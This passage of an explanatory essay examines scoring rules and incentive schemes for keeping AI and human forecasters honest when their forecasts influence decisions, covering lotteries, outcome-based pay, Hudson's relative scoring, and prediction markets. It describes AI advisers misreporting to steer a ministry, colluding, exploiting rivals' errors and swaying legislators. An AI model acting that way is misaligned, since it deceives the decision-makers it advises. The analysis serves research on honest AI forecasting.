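The multipliers exactly cancel the probabilities, so the adviser's expected loss becomes the loss for A plus the loss for B, as if the ministry could try both rules. The adviser no longer gains by steering the ministry towards the predictable rule, and the false forecast for A raises the expected loss by 0.09. Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will neglect questions that are less likely to be marked unless those questions count for proportionately more.

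The lottery means that the ministry must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. In this example that does little harm, since the average chance of success falls only from 50% to 48.75%. It would do far more harm if one option might cause a disaster. Chen and colleagues prove that this drawback is unavoidable, because honesty about every option is the only best policy in a decision market if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They also admit that it is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to hire the slower of two programmers at random. An adviser that doesn't believe the ministry will follow the lottery has the same incentives as it would without one. The ministry can set the odds after reading the forecasts, as long as none of them is zero.

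Lowering the chance that the lottery picks the worse rule makes the adviser's scores more variable. If rule B has a 5% chance and the ministry adopts it, an honest adviser's reweighted loss is 11.25 if B succeeds and 1.25 if it fails. When the ministry adopts A, the loss is always about 0.26. At a 1% chance, B's loss would be multiplied by 100 instead of 20. If the scores determine payments, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability shrinks. A decision-maker with a fixed budget can find the minimum chance an option needs by taking the largest payment it could require before reweighting and dividing that by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $20,000, the option needs at least a 5% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the risk of large payments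 to a third party, but the ministry would still have to adopt the worse rule if the lottery picked it.

The swings also make it slow to compare advisers by their track records. If one adviser reported honestly and another told the lie about rule A, each would need about 2,700 similar decisions before the expected difference between their average losses exceeded two standard errors. The reweighted score therefore gives advisers the right incentive long before it can reliably rank them. The lie could be detected sooner by looking only at the occasions when the lottery picked rule A. The rule would succeed half the time instead of the forecast 20%, and about 11 such occasions, or 220 decisions in all, should be enough to notice the difference.

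Random choice also helps separate what a decision causes from what merely tends to follow it, because once the odds are set, the draw doesn't depend on whether times are dangerous or calm. For this to work, the judge has to know the odds in each situation and use them as weights. Random choice also makes retraining much simpler. With single forecasts, retraining took several rounds and could end at very different numbers. Boeken and colleagues show that if every decision has some chance of being chosen and the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, one round of retraining with enough data produces a forecast that is both correct and stable.

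### Paying for good results

The ministry could instead pay the adviser for what it wants, a rule that works. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), study an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its result. They first show that rewarding the expert for accuracy can lead to bad recommendations. If the best option could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability and another option is certain to turn out badly, an expert paid by the Brier score will recommend the bad option.

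Their alternative is to give the expert a stake in the decision-maker's success. For example, the ministry could sell the adviser up to 100 shares, each of which pays $1 if the adopted rule succeeds, with the price per share rising evenly from $0 to $1. An adviser that expects a 50% chance of success will buy 50 shares, because each further share would cost more than the 50 cents it is expected to pay. The adviser spends about $12.50 and expects to receive $25. If it steered the ministry to rule B, it would buy 25 shares and expect a profit of only about $3.13. It therefore recommends rule A, and its purchase reveals that it gives A a 50% chance. The ministry can always follow the better forecast without having to hold a lottery.

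But shares of this kind show only how valuable the adviser expects the result to be on average. That is enough when a rule either succeeds or fails. If the ministry also wants to know the chance that companies will move abroad, or how widely the results might vary, adding a reward for accuracy on those questions could distort the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any reward for accuracy about something other than expected value can make predictable options more attractive to the adviser than good ones. With several experts, the ministry must also stop them from selling shares they do not own, because an expert who profits when the rule fails would have a reason to recommend a bad rule.

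Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper shows that if the ministry wants only a recommendation, it can get an honest one from a single expert without a lottery. This holds for a broad class of preferences, including maximising an expected value.

All these schemes require the ministry to put a value on results. A company can often use profit or its share price. For an AI licensing law, somebody has to decide how many months' delay to useful medical software would be worth a one-point fall in the risk of a serious accident. Legislators disagree about this trade-off, and fixing it in the adviser's pay formula would settle much of their debate before the vote. The ministry could avoid a formula by making its decision based on the forecasts and rating the result afterwards, but the adviser would then have a reason to please whoever does the rating.

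A badly chosen measure would also do more damage if the adviser were rewarded for improving it than if the adviser were scored on accuracy. If the ministry rewarded a fall in reported incidents, the adviser would benefit from recommending a rule that discourages companies from reporting them. Under the Brier score, it would only have to predict that companies would stop reporting.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

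A payment for results leaves the adviser free to be careless with its numbers. If it simply receives a fixed share of any success, it does equally well by reporting 90% for rule A as by reporting 50%, since the ministry adopts A either way. Boeken and colleagues (2025) add a small reward for accuracy about the adopted option. The score becomes

value of the result + Δ × accuracy,

with both value and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight Δ has to be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, so that no gain in accuracy can make up for a worse decision.

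The ministry values success at 1 and failure at 0, so the expected values of the two rules differ by 0.25, and Δ can be 0.2. Accuracy here is one minus the Brier loss. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If it reports 90% for rule A, its expected score falls to 0.618. If it steers the ministry to rule B, the score falls to about 0.41. The adviser now has a reason to steer the ministry to the better rule and to forecast that rule's outcome accurately. It still has no particular reason to be accurate about rule B, beyond keeping its forecast for B below its forecast for A.

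The weakness is that the ministry must know the gap between the rules before it has the forecasts it needs to work that gap out. Suppose rule B does little harm when it fails, so the ministry values B at 0.49 on average and A at 0.50. With Δ still at 0.2, the adviser would steer the ministry to B, because doing so would earn it 0.6525, compared with 0.65 for honesty.

This failure seems fairly mild. The adviser can gain at most Δ from greater accuracy, so it will never steer the ministry to an option worse by more than Δ. Here the ministry loses 0.01. A cautious ministry could choose a very small Δ and accept a weaker incentive for accuracy. Of the remedies for a single forecaster, this one has the requirements a decision-maker could most plausibly meet, provided it can agree on what a good result is worth.

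### Advisers with a stake of their own

So far the adviser has cared only about its score, but an AI adviser may also care which decision is made, since it may well belong to a company that the proposed rule would regulate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall instead of the park if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

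Boutilier's solution is to compensate the forecaster for decisions she dislikes. The mayor designs a payment which, added to whatever the forecaster gets out of the decision itself, works like an ordinary proper score. To do this exactly, the mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor knows it only roughly, Boutilier can still set limits on how far she will misreport and how much a bad decision will cost. (In this model the decision doesn't affect the weather, so it leaves out the untested option that made lying about rule A so easy.)

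The compensation might be a modest fee for a wedding-hall owner's cousin, but for an AI company facing a licensing law, it might have to match the profits lost from a delayed release. Few legislatures would pay that much for an honest forecast, and finding another adviser would be cheaper.

### Boards, grant-makers and legislatures

A company board is in the best position to use conditional forecasts. It can keep them confidential, it often agrees on what it wants, and it already knows how to pay people in shares. A board deciding whether to release a model in October or wait until January could ask an adviser to estimate the company's expected value in each case, and pay a little extra for accuracy. But an adviser paid in the company's shares has an incentive to recommend an early release that would raise profits, even if it would expose other people to more risk.

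Lotteries suit grant-makers best, because grant-makers make many similar decisions and lose little by choosing at random among borderline applications. A foundation could fund a random one in twenty of the proposals that its adviser ranked just below the line, and give those results twenty times the weight. It would also have to find out what happened to rejected projects to learn what its money had caused.

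Conditional forecasts would also have helped with the treaty between the United States and China that Scott Alexander asked about. The AI forecasters estimated how likely the treaty was, but a donor needs to know how much a donation would change that. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 2% might be an excellent use of money, even though both chances are low. If forecasters gave the probability with and without the campaign, a low forecast would be less likely to put off donors who could have raised it. But there will only be one such campaign at a time, so neither a lottery nor a long record could do much to keep the adviser honest about it.

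Forecasting the outcome of each possible decision is hardest for legislatures. They can't credibly promise to pass one in twenty of the bills they reject, their members disagree about what a good result would be, and investors and companies see the same forecasts that legislators do. Members' votes also partly depend on how dangerous they think AI is. The problem is easier for a ministry carrying out a law, which could try two versions of a rule in randomly chosen regions, as long as what happened in one region didn't affect the others.

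Some conditions will almost never come true. If the RAND forecasters who gave a federal AI law a 1% chance had also forecast the level of AI investment if it passed, there would have been about a 99% chance that nobody could ever score that second forecast. Multiplying the score by 100 if the law did pass would not fix this, because Congress does not decide at random, and the circumstances in which it rushed through an AI law just before the deadline would probably be very unusual. Forecasters would also need to know which laws counted, because a forecast of a law's effects depends on whether it requires licences for every large model or only a yearly report. A vague definition is less of a problem when forecasting whether a law will pass, since it causes trouble only in borderline cases.

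## Paying forecasters to beat each other

The ministry choosing between rule A and rule B could keep a single adviser honest about both only by holding a lottery. With two advisers it may be able to do without one. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes paying each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals. In Brier losses, this becomes

relative score = average loss of the rivals − own loss.

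Only the forecasts for the rule that the ministry adopts count, and the advisers' relative scores always add up to zero.

Rule A has a 50% chance of success and rule B has 25%, so two honest advisers would each expect to lose 0.25 if the ministry adopted A and about 0.19 if it adopted B. Since their losses are equal under either rule, their relative scores are zero, and neither gains by steering the ministry to B, the more predictable rule, or by making the outcome less predictable.

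### How the ministry has to choose

The main theorem also requires the ministry to judge each rule only by its most favourable forecast and adopt the rule for which that forecast is best. We can call this the optimistic method.

Suppose both advisers report 25% for B, but one lies and reports 20% for A while the other reports 50%. The most favourable forecast for A is 50%, so the ministry adopts A. The liar's expected loss is 0.34, against 0.25 for its rival, so its expected relative score is −0.09. When it was the only adviser, the same lie led the ministry to adopt B, so nobody tested the forecast for A.

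The theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no adviser could gain by changing only its own report. If there are at least two advisers and all of them know the true probabilities, there is an equilibrium in which every adviser reports honestly. In every equilibrium, the ministry adopts the rule it would prefer if it knew those probabilities, and every adviser is honest about that rule.

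With two advisers, either can guarantee a relative score of zero by copying the other, so both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. A set of reports is therefore not an equilibrium if either adviser could expect a score above zero by changing their report. For example, if both advisers report 20% for A, the ministry adopts B, and either could gain 0.09 by switching to 50%. If one adviser reports 60% for B, the ministry adopts B because of that forecast, and the other can earn 0.1225 by reporting the true 25%, which doesn't change the decision.

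The advisers can still lie, within limits, about the rule that the ministry rejects. If one adviser's forecast for B is inaccurate enough, its rival can exaggerate B's chance just enough to get B adopted, and win because its own error is smaller. This becomes worthwhile under the logarithmic score once the first adviser's forecast for B falls below about 8%, but it never does under the Brier score, so an adviser could report 0% for B without giving its rival a reason to do this.

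The ministry no longer has to put numbers on the results, as it did when it paid for good ones, but it still has to know which it prefers. It also has to commit to believing the more favourable of two conflicting forecasts, which would be hard to defend in public. The advisers agree in equilibrium, so the ministry should never have to do this, but the advisers have to expect that it would if they disagreed.

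Averaging the forecasts would be easier to defend. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that this works with two advisers, given a mild condition on the ministry's preferences, but it can fail with more. If six advisers all report 0% for A and 25% for B, no single adviser can raise A's average above 16.7% or lower B's below 20.8%. The ministry therefore adopts B whatever any one adviser does, and nobody gains by telling the truth about A. Following one adviser picked at random solves this, because a single honest adviser then has some chance of getting A adopted and beating the others.

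### Whether another score would do

Suppose a score treats all advisers, decisions and outcomes alike, and some way of choosing gives the guarantees above for any consistent set of preferences. Hudson also proves that such a score must have this relative form, apart from an optional added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, which an adviser can't affect. *Joint Scoring Rules* concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in deliberately.

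If the ministry also wants honest forecasts for rules it will probably reject, it can still hold a lottery. With relative scoring, the lottery only has to include options the ministry would be willing to try if it knew the truth, so it can leave out disastrous ones.

The method can also handle a long list of options, so each option can be described in detail. Vague descriptions let forecasts influence the outcome again. If "adopt a licensing rule" doesn't specify which models need a licence, a forecast might sway that choice later. A ministry could list 1,024 detailed versions of the rule and split them into two halves. It would ask what would happen if it continued the search within each half, keep the better half, and repeat. It would find the best version after only ten comparisons.

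### A simulated decision-maker

Hudson tested relative scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences chose an action at random, with higher odds for actions that looked better based on the forecasts.

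The training algorithm accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so it directly rewarded manipulation. Hudson compared ordinary scoring with two versions of relative scoring. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

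| Training | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Decision-maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Relative score (both versions) | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

A judge who saw only the forecasts for chosen actions would have preferred the manipulative models. The manipulation also reinforced itself during training, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by preventing that action and the less it gained from any correction that would make the action more likely.

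In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train this out of them. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as training in which forecasts couldn't affect the decision. Neither of two identical forecasters can beat the other by changing the decision, so only the training for accuracy remains. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and gave the decision-maker higher utility. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster then gains if the decision-maker takes the disputed action.

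The results held with averaged forecasts, the Brier score, more than two forecasters, and models first trained on historical data. But the setting was very different from AI policy. The simulated decision-maker faced the same kind of choice repeatedly and tried every action some of the time, so it tested many of the false forecasts. Nobody else could react to a forecast. A legislature votes once, and investors and companies can read the same forecasts and react to them. The experiments show that changing how forecasts are scored can remove an incentive to manipulate that researchers deliberately put into training. They don't show whether it would remove one that a large language model had picked up some other way.

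### Advisers who know different things

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose the first adviser does, but the second mistakenly reports 40% for A and 45% for B.

| First adviser's forecast for A | First adviser's forecast for B | Rule adopted | First adviser's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | +0.01 |
| 40% | 25% | B | +0.04 |

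The first adviser does better by leaving its rival's mistake uncorrected. Predictability no longer matters to the first adviser, because both advisers gain equally from a predictable rule, but it now has a reason to steer the ministry towards whichever rule its rival misjudges most. A completely ignorant rival makes things worse. If the second adviser answers 50% to everything, its Brier loss is always 0.25, and subtracting that constant in effect gives the first adviser the same incentives as the ordinary score.

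Relative scoring also discourages advisers from becoming equally well informed. An adviser that learns something about rule A and tells its rival raises the rival's score and lowers its own relative score. If all the advisers have the same information, they all score zero, so the ministry would have to pay a separate fee to make research worthwhile for them.

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists the case where advisers have different information as an open problem. Hudson has conjectured that if advisers published forecasts repeatedly and learned from each other's, they would come to hold the same beliefs. But an adviser might publish a misleading forecast early and profit from the mistakes its rivals then make.

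### Copies of one model

Two copies of the same model have the same information, so using them would seem to solve the information problem. This works if each copy treats the other's report as fixed, because it then expects to lose by 0.09 if it lies about A.

But a model might reason that its copy will report whatever it reports. The two would then always tie and earn zero, whether they both told the truth or both told the same lie, so the score would give the model no reason to prefer honesty. It is hard to predict whether a given model would reason this way. The training method in Hudson's experiment avoids the issue by freezing the rival copy during each update, but a model that can recognise its copy might still take it into account after deployment.

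Advisers from different companies may also have learned from much the same text and share its mistakes. If two advisers sincerely believe that A has a 20% chance, the ministry adopts B, both score zero, and nobody finds out that A was better. If all the advisers underestimated AI progress by the same amount, their relative scores would not reveal it, so a judge would also have to look at their ordinary scores.

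### Collusion and outside interests

Two advisers can't collude to raise their combined score, because it is always zero. With three advisers, two might collude against the third, but an adviser that knows the true probabilities and reports them never expects a negative relative score, whatever the other two do. Colluding advisers can expect to gain only from one that is badly informed.

Advisers have more reason to collude when they care about the decision itself. Suppose two AI companies run the advisers, and both dislike rule A because it would delay their products. They agree to report 20% for A, the ministry adopts B, and both score zero. Either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, but then the ministry would adopt A. The payment for a better forecasting score would have to be large to outweigh that. A third adviser with no stake in the decision could defeat the agreement under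 the optimistic method, where a single forecast of 50% is enough to get A adopted.

The optimistic method doesn't give the same protection against exaggeration. A company that wanted rule B could report 51% for it and get it adopted over everyone else's objections. With one rival, that would lower the company's relative score by about 0.07, which it might consider a small loss in exchange for choosing its own regulation.

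### A single public forecast

So far the advisers have given a forecast for each possible decision. Relative scoring helps less with a single forecast of whether the AI bill will pass, because the advisers may have audiences of different sizes. In the earlier example of a widely read adviser and an obscure one, the expected losses were 0.210 and 0.2325, so the widely read adviser would earn a relative score of 0.0225 just for having a larger audience.

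The organisers can prevent this by choosing one adviser in advance and publishing its forecast first. The rival sees that forecast before submitting its own, which stays sealed until the vote. If the publisher reports 85%, the bill's chance is 74.5%, and a rival that understands legislators will report 74.5%. The publisher loses to it by 0.105², or about 0.011. If the publisher reports 70%, the rival does too, and they tie.

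If the rival is well informed, the publisher's expected penalty is always the squared gap between its forecast and the true chance. Boeken and colleagues proposed scoring forecasts by this squared gap, but they needed two or more comparable outcomes to estimate it. Here a single vote is enough, because subtracting the rival's loss removes the part of the publisher's loss that comes from the vote's unpredictability.

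Hudson proves that, if a fixed point exists, all the advisers report the same one in any equilibrium under this arrangement, and none prefers one fixed point to another. In the funding example, the publisher would have no preference among 10%, 60% and 90%. This removes the Brier score's incentive to favour extremes, but gives the publisher no reason to choose the forecast that is best for the company or anyone else. If no forecast can be correct, as with the regulator who steps in above 50%, the publisher loses to its rival whatever it forecasts, and the organisers would have to pay it to take part.

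The organisers must choose whose forecast to publish before anyone submits one. Suppose two advisers both plan to report 10% for the funding round, and a coin toss afterwards decides which forecast investors will see. One adviser switches to 85%. If investors see its forecast, the true chance becomes 86.4% and it beats its rival by about 0.584. If they see its rival's, the chance stays at 10% and it loses by 0.5625. On average it beats its rival, because it can sometimes move the true chance away from its rival's forecast.

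### Prediction markets

A prediction market also has many competing forecasters, and it publishes a single number. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which each trader submits one forecast and earns a proper score for it. The market price is the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and the true probability depends on that price.

A trader with a small share can barely move the price, so it does best by forecasting accurately. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the amount by which a trader overstates the chance is

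its share of the capital × slope of the response function × (its forecast − 50%).

If every share is small enough, the price is as close to a fixed point as one likes. For the AI bill, where the slope is 0.3, the formula gives the following equilibria.

| Traders | Market price | True chance of passage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 74.5% |
| Two, with equal shares | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| Ten, with equal shares | 70.9% | 70.3% |
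| One with 60%, many small ones with the rest | 74.0% | 71.2% |

In the last case, the large trader reports about 76%, and the small traders report the correct 71.2%. A small trader's report is therefore a more accurate forecast than the price. But if legislators also relied on small traders' reports, they would no longer be responding to the price.

The result assumes that all the traders know the response function and forecast once, at the same time. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that an equilibrium exists, and they leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly or have private information.

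Real markets have many small traders. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks and found that the median user placed 46 trades, with an average value of $6.50. But the theorem needs every trader's share to be small, and 11% of the accounts placed at least 1,000 trades each. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the price depends on the trading volume of people whose positions don't follow their politics, even if the whole pool of traders is unrepresentative. This is reassuring about partisan bias, but it also means we can't tell from the number of small accounts whether a few large ones dominate.

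AI could concentrate these markets further. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has already given AI models tools to research questions and trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. If ten traders with equal shares all run the same model, and each copy treats the others' forecasts as fixed, the price of the AI bill should be 70.9%. If each copy expects the others to match it, they behave like a single trader, and the price rises to 85%.

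When a large trader distorts a market's price, other traders may not correct it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among people who partly follow the market price, and examines how that trader can move the price lastingly. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) also predicts that manipulation can shift prices in the long run, for instance because other traders treat the manipulated price as information.

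### Traders who can change the event

A trader may also be able to change the event directly, rather than through the prediction market's price. The clearest evidence comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays out if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it began. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the contract launched, large Bitcoin orders began arriving on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window. Bitcoin's price then partly reversed, which suggests that the orders weren't based on real news.

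Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In ordinary windows, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the manipulated windows, it lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it. Over about two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, mostly from retail traders. The researchers identified these accounts by their profits and did not observe their intentions, but the accounts only broke even in the other windows.

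In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds, and the manipulation largely disappeared. Organisers of AI questions could sometimes do the same, for example by asking about a company's average benchmark score over several tests, but they can't average a vote on a bill.

The theorem in *Joint Scoring Rules* covers advisers who can affect the outcome only through their forecasts. Competition between forecasters gives no protection when an adviser can also affect the outcome in other ways, and it may even add to the temptation to do so. If every rival forecasts that the AI bill will pass, an adviser able to sway the last few legislators could forecast that it will fail, persuade them to vote against it, and beat every rival.

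### How tournaments score

Metaculus already uses relative scoring. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's peer score as their logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three advisers give the AI bill 55%, 70% and 85%, and it passes. Their peer scores are about −34, +2 and +31, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

This is the formula that Hudson's theorem requires, but its other conditions mostly don't hold. The forecasters have different information, and no decision-maker has promised to act on the most favourable forecast. On an ordinary question, such as whether a bill will pass, they also give a single probability rather than one for each possible decision. Metaculus publishes a running median of everyone's forecasts, though it often hides the median at first to prevent copying. When many people forecast, no one can move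 the median much, so each has little to gain from trying to influence the event through it. This resembles a market of small traders, although the theorem about markets concerns an average, not a median.

To set prizes, Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores over the tournament and divides the money in proportion to the square of that total. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus describes this formula as essentially proper if the tournament has enough independent questions.

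When a contest has few questions, an adviser can have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an adviser's total is zero before the last question, and all its rivals give the AI bill the correct 70% chance of passing. If it agrees with them, it finishes on zero and wins nothing. If it reports 90% and the bill passes, it gains about 25 points and a share of the prize. If the bill fails, it loses about 110 points but no money. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate even if nobody reads its forecast. If legislators do read it, exaggerating also makes a prize more likely, because it makes the bill more likely to pass.

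*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) criticised Metaculus's earlier tournaments for rewarding entrants who distorted their probabilities to improve their chance of finishing in the top few places, and for discouraging entrants from sharing information. The current prize rules, which date from March 2024, reduce the incentive to distort probabilities in long tournaments. They still discourage sharing information, because forecasters who help a rival lower their own peer score.
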